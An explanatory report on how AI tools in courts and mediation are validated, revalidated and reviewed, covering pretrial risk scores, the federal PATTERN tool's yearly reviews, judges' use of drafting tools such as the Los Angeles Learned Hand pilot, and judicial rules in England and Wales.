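# Continuous human review of AI tools in courts and mediation: why testing them once is not enough

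## AI tools in courts and mediation, and what it means to validate one

Courts, probation services and mediation providers use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, summarise filings, draft rulings and help people settle disputes. Researchers may validate such a tool, usually before it goes into service, by studying how well it performs on cases whose outcomes they already know. In continuous review, people sample the tool's outputs and outcomes for as long as it is in use, compare them with set limits, and can correct or stop the tool. How much a validation can establish, and how much remains for later review, depends on what the tool produces.

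### The tools in use

*Responsible AI Use for Judges*, Texas Bar Practice's guidelines for US courts, distinguishes AI that classifies or predicts from generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt.

Risk assessment tools are formulas that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. A leading US example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). It combines facts such as age, prior convictions and earlier missed hearings into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The judge sees these before deciding on release. Each area has its own table for converting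 scores into suggested release conditions, so two people with identical scores can face different conditions in different counties. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes the tool's scoring manual, lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users and reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Dutch probation officers have used a comparable formula, OxRec.

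Legal research and drafting tools run on language models, systems that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uploads the filings in a case to one of these tools and asks for a timeline, questions to put to a lawyer, or statements in the evidence that look discriminatory. He sometimes has the tool draft the ruling after he has decided the case himself, in areas of law he knows well. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is piloting a tool of this kind.

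Other software transcribes or translates speech. Judges in England and Wales hope to use AI for transcription and for anonymising judgments, according to Chambers' *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) lists transcription among the pilots already under way there.

Some tools serve the public directly. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), a report from a conference at Stanford Law School, describes a multilingual chatbot in Florida that takes people without a lawyer through their court filings. The litigant reads the chatbot's answer and acts on it, but may be unable to tell whether it is right.

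Negotiation tools range from programs that offer legal information to ones that calculate which issues each party should win. Zelenikow (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian body for small claims, housing disputes and some motor injuries. Its Solution Explorer asks about the dispute and offers legal information and letter templates. The program follows fixed rules, and many people would not call it AI. If that fails to settle the dispute, the parties negotiate on a confidential platform, then with a facilitator or mediator, and finally a tribunal member decides. Split-Up, an Australian system, uses machine learning to predict how a court would divide a divorcing couple's property, so that each side knows what it could expect if talks failed. Its makers built it on 103 family court judgments, and a newer service, Amica,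 emulates it. Family Winner calculates which issues each party should win based on how much each cares about them.

### How widely judges use them

The best US figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 serving federal judges, taking the same proportion of each type (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals). They received 112 replies (22.3%). Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Linna believes this is the first study of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

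The share of judges who think of themselves as AI users is closer to half than to 61.6%. When asked in the same questionnaire what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although fifteen of them had just reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly. The most widely tried tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a long-established legal database (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents they file in cases, and 4.5% to inform decisions.

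With 112 replies, the margin of error is up to nine percentage points either way, and that accounts only for chance. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or those who use it may have preferred to keep quiet. The response rate ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, of whom six replied. Judges also answered for their staff, and some did not know whether their clerks used AI.

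Surveys that select judges differently report different results. The National Center for State Courts surveyed judges it had identified as early adopters, and all of them used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Only 10 to 12% of the 135 judges surveyed in San Diego County replied, Saxena reports. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which administers the courts, surveyed 1,041 judges and found that 84% used AI, up from 13.3% in 2024, according to Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Two-thirds of the Brazilian users draft case documents with it, so the very low drafting figure for US federal judges can't be generalized to courts elsewhere.

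### How a validation study works

To validate a tool that predicts an event, researchers run it on past cases and measure how well its predictions match what happened afterwards. Severson and colleagues did this for the PSA in New Mexico, where one county adopted it in 2017 and 12 of 13 judicial districts had it by December 2025.

The researchers began with 53,268 cases and kept 10,872. They set out to exclude people who stayed in jail throughout, because they had no chance to miss a hearing, and people whose cases closed within three days of release (though their table lists only 83.4% of the final sample as released). They lost many more cases to bad records. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the logs that jails supplied were handwritten or poorly scanned. Only two of six districts remained in the sample, and one of them supplied about three-quarters of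 it. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of people, so the researchers could not test whether the tool works equally well across racial groups, which is a normal part of validating the PSA.

The choice of cases can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Zelenikow recounts that Split-Up's developers threw out judgments that stopped their program from learning, and that family court judges later told the developers these came from one rogue judge. Leaving them out may well have made the program a better adviser, but a test on the remaining judgments would overstate how well it predicts the decisions of a court where such a judge still sits.

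Running the tool mostly requires consistency. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) requires courts to define each factor and each outcome exactly as the original researchers did. If a court counts missed hearings differently, it is using a different tool from the one the researchers tested.

The next step is to compare the scores with outcomes. In New Mexico, 90.0% of people with the lowest failure-to-appear score came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. Researchers usually summarize such results as an AUC (area under the curve), which for reoffending is the chance that a tool scores a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Severson and colleagues found AUCs of 0.713 for failure to appear, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for the violence flag.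 By the benchmarks they use, these are good, fair and poor respectively. Of the people with a violence flag, 12.7% went on to new violent criminal activity, compared with 4.7% of those without one, so about seven out of eight people with a flag did not.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. Calibration is how closely its predicted rates match actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people it scores at 20% will reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, as with these ten invented defendants.

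| Person | Predicted chance of reoffending | Reoffended? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes |
| B | 85% | Yes |
| C | 80% | No |
| D | 70% | Yes |
| E | 60% | No |
| F | 55% | No |
| G | 50% | No |
| H | 45% | No |
| I | 35% | No |
| J | 30% | No |

Three people reoffended and seven did not, which makes 21 possible pairs of one from each group. The person who reoffended had the higher score in every pair except one, where D scored below C. This gives an excellent AUC of 20/21, or 0.95. But the predictions average 60%, which implies six reoffenders, and there were only three. If the maker halved every score, the average would fall to 30% and match the actual rate, while the AUC would stay at 0.95 because the order had not changed. A court that detained everyone scoring above 50% would jail six people using the original scores and none using the halved scores.

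The same problem appears in real data. The AUC for failure to appear was almost identical in New Mexico's two districts (0.704 and 0.700), although 78.9% of defendants came to court in one and 65.0% in the other. Defendants in the district with the lower appearance rate had higher scores on average, which explains some of the gap. But the AUCs don't show whether a score of 3 means the same risk in both districts, which a judge using the score needs to know.

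### Testing a tool that writes

Testers can check a risk score against whether the predicted event eventually happens, but a draft ruling has no such outcome to check. Two careful judges can write different orders on the same motion and both be right. The order the judge finally signs is a poor standard for comparison, because the draft may have influenced it. Testers therefore divide the text into parts and check the ones they can.

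Citations are the easiest part to check. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool out of curiosity for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. A tester can catch fake cases by looking each one up in a database. Saxena reports an error that this check would miss, from a case before the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, in which a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. A tester has to open the cited case to find that error, and has to understand the case to tell whether it supports the point.

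Reviewers have to check facts against the case file. Another judge in the survey had heard from a colleague about an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. A reader could not detect that error from the summary alone. Legal reasoning is harder to check because there is no answer to look up. Experienced lawyers have to grade it, preferably against criteria set beforehand, and they will sometimes disagree on the grade.

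This testing produces an error rate. Wu reports that a 2024 Stanford University study found mistakes in answers to 17% to 33% of queries to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then. If so, the published rate applies to products that courts no longer use.

Transcription is simpler to test, because a person can transcribe the same recording and compare the two transcripts word by word. Settlement proposals are the hardest to test, since almost any terms that both sides freely accept could count as right.

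### Five forms of checking

In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which sets out policy for England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises "robust testing" and describes expectations for oversight and review. These terms can refer to quite different work. In the table, the provider is the body that makes a tool and the deployer is the court or service that uses it.

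| Form | Who does it | When | On what material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Researchers, for the provider or deployer | Usually before use | Past cases with known outcomes, or test questions |
| Revalidation | Researchers | Later, often after some years | Newer cases with known outcomes |
| Output check | The judge, clerk, probation officer or mediator who will use the output | Each time, before acting on it | One output and the file behind it |
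| Continuous review | A standing team with power to correct or stop the tool | Throughout use | A sample of live outputs, and outcomes as they arrive |
| Audit | People who do not run the tool day to day | On a set date, or after a problem | The tool, its records and its use, against stated criteria |

The timing of validation is often less strict than the table suggests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) urges courts to validate a tool locally before adopting it, because performance varies so much from place to place. New Mexico began extending the PSA beyond its first county in about February 2020, but the statewide validation appeared in December 2025.

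The tool has also been revalidated in Bernalillo, that first county. A 2021 study of 10,289 cases found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed hearings and new criminal activity, and 0.57 for the violence flag. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024), which used data up to June 2023, found similar AUCs, between 0.58 and 0.69. It also found that some of the age-related items in the formula had almost no relation to outcomes in the county, which no judge could have noticed from reading scores one at a time.

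Output checks are by far the most common form, if judges describe their own habits accurately. In the Brazilian survey, 97.1% said they always review what the tools produce. A reader with the file open can catch a false quotation but would not discover that a tool doubles everyone's estimated risk, as in the ten-person example, because each score looks plausible by itself. Discovering that requires comparing many cases. Revalidation and continuous review both do this, but revalidation ends in a report, whereas the people who run a continuous review can halt the tool. They also need to know where courts have used it, but 62.1% of the Brazilian judges who use AI say they never disclose that use in their documents, according to Veja.

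There are four main views on which of these checks a court or mediation provider needs. Supporters of periodic testing would validate a tool before use and revalidate it at fixed intervals. Others would rely on the judge or mediator, who reads each output and answers for the decision. Advocates of continuous review want a standing team that samples live outputs and outcomes and can stop the tool. Opponents would keep the tools out of decisions of this kind because they think no amount of checking makes them acceptable there.

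## The case for testing before use and re-testing at fixed intervals

Tool publishers, researchers and legislators have all backed validation and revalidation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research urges courts to validate the PSA locally, and Severson and Ferguson have revalidated it in New Mexico. The US First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to revalidate a risk assessment tool for federal prisoners every year. People can support these studies without holding the view discussed here, which is that the studies are enough and nobody needs to watch the tool between them.

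### Why a schedule might be enough

A risk assessment tool is usually a table of points. In PATTERN, the federal prison tool, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age in the formula for general reoffending. The points stay the same until someone rewrites the table, so a test result should hold for as long as the people the tool scores, and the way staff use it, stay much the same. Both do change after validation, which researchers call drift, but they tend to do so over years, and a study every year or every three years may well be soon enough to notice. This argument is much weaker for products that their makers keep updating, such as the legal research tools that Stanford researchers tested in 2024.

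A time-limited study can also go deeper than routine monitoring. Outside researchers can ask for the original data and code, rebuild the tool from scratch and publish what they find. They didn't build the tool and don't run it, so they have less reason to defend it. If they use the same definitions and methods each time, a court can compare results from year to year.

Cost also favors periodic testing, because a court can hire a university team for one study every few years, whereas a standing review team is a permanent expense. Two lead consultants carry out the PATTERN reviews, which cover about 130,000 prisoners, with help from a statistician and the prison system's research office. A small court has no such office, and poor records can ruin even a well-designed study, as the missing release logs in New Mexico nearly did.

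### PATTERN and the yearly duty

The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) on people serving sentences. It is not a court tool, but no court tool is subject to a comparable legal requirement for yearly testing with such a detailed public record.

The tool has four formulas, which predict general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. Each adds points for things like age, criminal history and misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for finishing programmes. The total places a person at minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the bureau uses the higher of the person's general and violent ratings.

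The line between low and medium risk matters most. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn another five days, provided their risk has not risen over two assessments. Over 360 days of programmes, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120.

The First Step Act requires the attorney general to "review, validate, and release publicly" its risk assessment system every year, according to the *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The yearly review must include a statistical validation, an evaluation of whether the scores respond to changes people make in prison, and a comparison of reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners from different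 demographic groups.

PATTERN had already passed a large validation when this duty first came due. The institute hired three developers in April 2019, and the department released the tool that July. The law allowed only 210 days for the work, and a government shutdown took up part of that. The developers built the formulas using data on 149,269 people who left prison in fiscal years 2009 to 2013 and tested them on another 73,701 who left in the following two years. The AUCs, which measure how well a tool ranks people by risk, were between 0.77 and 0.80, higher than is common for such tools in US prisons. The department revised the tool after public comment, and the bureau began using the new version, 1.2, in January 2020.

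### What the first review found

In August 2020 the institute hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, who had not built the tool, to review it. They went through the developers' data, code and documents, and by autumn they had found a series of mistakes.

Some were simple errors in the published scoring tables, which the bureau had copied onto the sheets its staff used. Three items had the wrong points and one formula had the wrong cut-offs. The worst error doubled the points for criminal history in the formula for violent reoffending by women, so a woman with the longest record got 20 points instead of 10. If her correct total was 12, she belonged in the low band (3 to 19), but the error raised her to 22, which was medium. The original validation could not have caught this, because the developers had used the correct points in their analysis.

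The developers had also defined some items wrongly. They had measured people's age on release, while prison staff have to use age on the day of the assessment, and eleven other items had the same problem with dates. The completed programmes item counted people who had only taken part. The work programmes item counted each day in a prison industry job as a separate programme. People who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential course, which is worth fewer points. Staff mostly scored these items as the manual described them, so they were applying weights that the developers had calculated using different definitions.

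Hester and Labrecque corrected the items and ran the developers' method again. The weights changed for 37 of 60 possible item scores. They and the bureau's researchers then separately scored everyone in custody on November 28, 2020, with both the old version and the provisional new one, and checked that their results agreed.

| Effect of correcting the formula | People |
|---|---|
| In custody and scored on both versions | 130,669 |
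| Changed risk category | 14,170 |
| Crossed the line between low and medium or high | 5,478 |
| Of those, moved down to low | 2,893 |
| Of those, moved up from low | 2,585 |

The old version therefore put about one person in nine in a different category from the one the corrected formula would have given. For 2,893 of them, the old rating could deny them the extra credit. The department said in its defence that nobody had lost credits yet, because the pandemic had kept people from completing programmes. But it had also used PATTERN scores then as one of several factors in deciding who could move to home confinement.

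The department was slow to act on the findings. The first edition of the report, published on January 20, 2021, contained a promise to reassess all 14,170 people. A revised edition limited this to the 1,745 whose category changed because of the scoring-table errors alone, on the grounds that the attorney general had not approved the new version. The bureau corrected the tables but kept the faulty weights until the department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, about a year and a half after the reviewers found the problem. The reviewers also postponed the statistical revalidation until they had a corrected tool to test, so the first yearly report contained none.

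This is still the best evidence for periodic testing. Because of the yearly duty, outsiders examined the code and found errors that the developers, an expert committee and a public consultation had all missed. They did so by comparing the code with the manual, a check that a court could also require before a tool goes into service. An AUC alone would have given little warning of the errors, because version 1.2 had scored between 0.77 and 0.79, about the same as its corrected successor.

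### Scoring by hand

The bureau's own researchers found another large fault when they checked how staff were filling in the forms. They used a program to calculate each person's score from prison records and compared the results with the risk levels staff had entered. More than 20% differed, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Hester and Labrecque repeated the comparison and got the same result.

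Staff had recorded only the final risk level and not the points for each item, so the researchers had to collect paper forms to find out what had gone wrong. The errors were most common in complicated items, such as misconduct and programmes. In August 2021 the bureau switched to software that takes the information directly from its databases.

The statistical validations would have missed this problem because the reviewers calculate everyone's score from the records. This tests the formula as it should work, not whether case managers added up the points correctly, and here hand-scoring errors put more people in the wrong category than the faulty weights did. The yearly reviews do have the advantage of bringing these checks together in one public document, but a law that required only an AUC would not have led anyone to check the paper forms.

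Automation hasn't removed every difference between the tested tool and the one in use. The formula treats people waiting for a high school equivalency course as not enrolled, while the bureau counts them as taking part. The reviewers reported this difference in 2023, and it still existed when they wrote the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

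### How the corrected version performed

For version 1.3, the bureau's researchers rebuilt the original data, and the reviewers used it to calculate new weights. The reviewers then tested the formulas on people who had left prison in fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), published in an academic journal, also reported a validation. The reviewers are not fully independent, because the department that owns the tool also pays for the reviews and decides what to do about them.

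The fourth report covers 40,293 people who left prison in fiscal year 2019. The reports count people as reoffending if police arrest them again, except for minor traffic offences, or if they return to federal custody. The three-year reoffending rates for men were 9.6% at minimum risk, 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium risk and 77.5% at high risk. The AUCs for the last assessment before release were between 0.745 and 0.776, with follow-ups of one to three years.

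Between the group the reviewers used to set the weights and the 2019 group, the share of people under 26 fell from 14.3% to 8.2%, and the share with a violent offence rose from 26.1% to 31.3%. The tool still ranked people about as well as before, which supports the claim that a fixed formula deteriorates slowly, if at all, at least in ranking.

The reviewers also tested whether the scores respond to what people do in prison, as the Act requires. Among men with at least two assessments, 30.5% had moved to a lower level of general risk by the last one. Of those who moved down, 35.5% reoffended within three years, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed at the same level and 64.8% of those who moved up. Ageing accounted for about a third of the average fall in men's general scores. A routine check of outputs would probably not include this kind of analysis, which needs two assessments and years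 of outcomes for thousands of people.

### Tests across racial and ethnic groups

If a tool is equally well calibrated for two groups, people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The reviewers tested this for five racial and ethnic groups on all four formulas. In the second report, 28 of 48 tests showed a statistically significant difference. Even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large, so the size of the differences matters more than how many there are.

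The formula for general reoffending showed no significant difference between Black and white men who left prison in fiscal years 2014 and 2015. It then overestimated Black men's risk, relative to white men with the same scores, by 2% for the 2016 group, 3% for the 2017 group and 6.6% for the 2019 group. It underestimated Native American men's risk by 12.5% for the 2019 group.

Among men who did not reoffend within three years, the general formula had placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men at medium or high risk. Part of this difference arises because the groups differ on items such as criminal history. No tool can equalise every such measure when groups reoffend at different rates. But the gap at equal scores is a separate problem, which the institute calls its leading concern about PATTERN.

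Comparable yearly studies are a good way to find this kind of slow change. A single study would have shown a gap of 2% or 3%, which a court might reasonably tolerate, but the series shows that the gap grew while the formula stayed the same. The reviewers think changes in arrest rates may explain some of the growth.

The gap remains even though it has been identified. In April 2022 the department moved the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact but did not change people's scores. The institute has since brought in another statistician and is still looking for a solution.

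In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), Marissa Gerchick and Brandon Buskey of the American Civil Liberties Union complain that these reports keep revealing new errors in PATTERN. They ask how the public can be confident that the tool will work in future. This is partly unfair to periodic testing, since without review the same errors would have existed but gone unreported. But their question is reasonable to ask of a department that left known faults in place for more than a year.

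They also object to measuring reoffending by rearrest, arguing that police arrest some groups more readily than others and that many arrests never lead to a conviction. If they are right, yearly studies that use rearrest will repeat the same bias, however carefully researchers conduct them. In September 2023 the bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconvictions instead. A year later the institute still could not say when the data would be ready.

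### Why the results arrive late

The fourth report, the review for 2023, came out in August 2024 and covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Most of the delay comes from the three-year follow-up period, which did not end until September 30, 2022 for someone released on September 30, 2019. The reviewers then had to collect and analyse the arrest records and get the report through the department.

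| Yearly report | Published | When the people in the newest group left prison | Time from the last release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2021 | No revalidation | – |
| Second | December 2021 | Fiscal year 2017 | Over 4 years |
| Third | March 2023 | Fiscal year 2018 | About 4½ years |
| Fourth | August 2024 | Fiscal year 2019 | Nearly 5 years |

The follow-up accounts for three years of each delay. The rest grew from a little over a year to almost two.

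Because of the delay, everyone in these studies had left prison before the bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020. The reviewers worked out afterwards what scores these people would have received. So none of the four reports shows how the tool performs once staff use it and it affects when people go home. The fifth report was to cover people who left between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include some whom the bureau had scored on PATTERN before release. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic changed both early releases and policing.

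A shorter follow-up would help. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* added results after one and two years. In the 2019 group, the AUC for general reoffending by men was 0.750 after one year and 0.775 after three, so the one-year result was a fair guide to how well the tool ranked people, though not to how many would reoffend, which rose from 28.5% of men after one year to 46.8% after three. But the reviewers published both sets of results for the same people at the same time, and so lost the main advantage of a shorter follow-up, which is getting results sooner. With a one-year follow-up and the same time for analysis, the 2024 report could have covered people who left prison in fiscal year 2021, well after the tool came into use.

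### Whether the intervals hold

The National Institute of Justice has promised to publish its findings annually, but the gaps between reports have lengthened from 11 months to 15 and then 17. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' public list, *AG Reports on FSA*, had no PATTERN review after the fourth. It did include a September 2024 review with almost the same title, but that review concerns a separate system for assessing prisoners' needs. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new First Step Act office in September, with duties that include monitoring compliance with the law and evaluating programmes, but the announcement does not mention revalidating PATTERN.

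California set a longer interval for pretrial risk assessment tools. Senate Bill 36, which became law in 2019, requires pretrial services agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and at least once every three years after that. The longer interval gives small counties time to build up enough cases to study, and it is roughly the gap between the two Bernalillo County studies.

Follow-up is easier for pretrial tools because researchers need to track people only until their cases end. The newest cases in the second Bernalillo study were at most about 18 months old when it came out, far more recent than anything in the PATTERN reports. But with three years between studies, a county that installed a faulty update the day after finishing one study could use the wrong scores for almost three years before researchers checked again.

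## The case for relying on the judge or mediator who reads each output

Between validation studies, the main check on a tool is the person who reads its output. Courts in several countries rely heavily on this check, especially for tools that summarise files or draft text. It is reasonable to think a court needs nothing else, since the reader already has the case file, has to answer for the result and costs the court nothing extra, though few judges say so outright.

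### The judge's responsibility

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he took "full personal responsibility" for the text and already knew the answer to the task he gave the tool, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The guidance that judges there have followed since October 2025 also holds them personally responsible for anything that goes out in their name and says they must always read the underlying documents, according to the full text in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*.

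After a newspaper found non-existent cases in a judge's decision, Quebec's courts adopted guidelines stating that "no error can be attributed to the tool used", according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. In South Africa, Judge Ingrid Opperman accepts AI as an assistant but not as a "verifier of last instance", according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*.

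These rules give one named person a strong reason to look for mistakes. A review team might weaken that reason, because a judge who knows colleagues have approved a tool may read its drafts less carefully and blame the team if something goes wrong.

Judges have also long worked from other people's drafts. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, Rob Oftring, spokesman for the Los Angeles County Superior Court, compares the use of AI to the work of research attorneys and law clerks, who already summarise, research and draft for judges. Courts expect the judge to notice errors in a clerk's memos, and don't usually keep statistics on how often they occur.

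Holding judges responsible for errors doesn't settle whether reading is enough, however. Two courts that do so still don't trust the judge's reading to catch every error. The High Court of Gujarat, in India, holds judges personally responsible for every order but bars them from using AI to write judgments "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", according to Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. Quebec's judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to draft their legal reasoning.

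### Reasons, appeals and independence

A judge usually has to explain an important ruling in writing. The losing side's lawyers, who know the case well, then read it and have good reason to look for a fake citation or a misstated fact. If they find one, they can ask the judge to correct it or appeal to a higher court. This checking goes on all the time, and it works even if nobody knows that the judge used AI, because the error is in the text.

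It works less well for people who can't afford a lawyer or an appeal. Two legal aid groups told the Los Angeles Times that courts in Los Angeles County and elsewhere are also failing to keep word-for-word records of many hearings because they are short of court reporters. Without a transcript, it is hard to show a higher court that a ruling misdescribed what a witness said. Appeal courts have also begun to use the same tools. The Michigan Supreme Court uses Learned Hand, the software that Los Angeles is testing, to review applications for permission to appeal. If the trial judge had used Learned Hand on the same case, the software could miss the same point at both stages.

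There is a good case that outside supervision of judges' AI use could threaten judicial independence. The government is a party to every state prosecution and to most immigration and benefits appeals. If its officials could read the questions a judge put to an AI tool, or the drafts the judge rejected, they would see how the judge was thinking before the ruling came out. A judge who knew this might avoid asking some questions. Under the October 2025 guidance, judges in England and Wales don't generally have to describe their preparatory work. When a member of the UK Parliament asked in December 2025 what safeguards covered AI in the courts, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025), though she didn't claim that outside supervision would threaten independence.

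This is a good reason to keep ministers and officials away from judges' working papers, but a much weaker reason to do without review. Judges could run the review themselves, or give reviewers only the tool's outputs with the judge's name and notes removed. HM Courts & Tribunals Service, the government agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, treats human oversight as a way of protecting judicial independence. The principles in its *using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) rule out AI decisions where human oversight is essential to uphold that independence.

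### When the reader is a mediator

Mediators can't impose a settlement, so a bad proposal from a tool has to get past the mediator and then each of the parties, any of whom can refuse it. The parties also know things that aren't in any file. A father will notice if a draft parenting plan has him collecting the children on a day when he works, but an outside reviewer wouldn't. If talks fail, the parties can usually still go to court.

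But people can only refuse a bad proposal if they can tell it is bad. Suppose a divorcing woman sees a prediction from a tool like Split-Up that a court would give her 45% of the property, when the true figure is nearer 55%. She may gladly accept 48%, and a mediator who has seen the same prediction has no reason to warn her.

Mediation also lacks the later checks that courts have. A settlement doesn't come with a judge's written reasons, the talks are usually confidential, and a party who regrets the deal can generally undo it only on narrow grounds such as fraud or pressure. The right to refuse a settlement does protect the parties, but only before they sign.

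### The Los Angeles pilot

The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing how a drafting tool made by Learned Hand might work under a judge's supervision. In February 2026 it gave half a dozen civil judges access to the tool. According to the company's announcement, the court is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year.

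The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge uploads the papers in a case, and the software summarises them, researches the law and drafts a tentative ruling. California judges often publish these provisional decisions before a hearing so that the lawyers can respond. The software can use samples of the judge's writing to match their style. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded the company in 2024 and says courts in ten states use the product.

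Judges in the pilot must "review and edit" a draft before they adopt it. The software links its statements to their source documents, and a feature called Deep Verify checks each sentence of a draft order against its sources. These features should make invented citations and quotations much easier to catch. They help less with omissions, because a judge who follows every link in a summary will still not find an argument it left out.

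The Los Angeles Times reports that court officials also promised an independent review of AI-assisted orders before they are published, but it doesn't specify who would do it or what they would look for. If the reviewers are people other than the judge, the court is already relying on more than the judge's own reading.

The contract is worth about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. The work so far is mostly on civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial. According to the news site CalMatters, the contract also includes a roadmap for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases (probate mainly covers wills and estates). In criminal cases, it could cover motions to exclude evidence and requests from convicted people for another hearing. Officials would not detail how they will decide whether the tool is safe enough for these areas.

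Accounts of how judges use the tool conflict. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court is testing it on motions that judges have already decided, and is "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. Yet the contract allows tests on live cases, and a duty to edit drafts before adopting them makes little sense if the cases are over. Tests on old motions help the court evaluate the software by comparing each draft with the real ruling, but they are much less useful for showing whether a busy judge would catch a mistake in an open case.

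Litigants may not know about the tool. The Los Angeles court refused to say whether it tells them, as did the court in neighbouring Riverside County, where staff attorneys use Learned Hand to draft research memos under a $10,000 agreement. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. Since judges in the Los Angeles pilot have to edit every draft, they may never have to disclose that they used the tool.

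Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worries that a judge who reads a tentative ruling before forming a view will lean towards it. Two judges who spoke anonymously raised the same concern, though one has never used the tool. Experiments can test these predictions about how people read.

A talk in March also alarmed one of those judges. At the talk, two senior criminal judges said the tool could help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe racial bias affected. The court later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not started using the tool this way. Klapper said his company would have to develop any such feature with the court and evaluate it for bias.

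The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot. A useful evaluation would record how often judges changed a draft, what they changed and which errors they missed. Without those figures, nobody outside the court can tell what effect the duty to review and edit has.

### The rules in England and Wales

Under the position statement that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published on 9 October 2026, judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use in their work, and they remain fully accountable for it (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). AI must not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

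The judiciary began with tasks it considers lower-risk. Pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, administrative work and rewriting text in plainer language. They also examined how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. A court should find out both before it relies on its judges to do the checking. Rose reports that lessons from the pilots shaped the statement but gives no figures.

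Los Angeles is testing bolder uses of AI. A tool that drafts a ruling before the judge has reached a view would be hard to reconcile with the English rule on reasoning. The October 2025 guidance also advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify independently.

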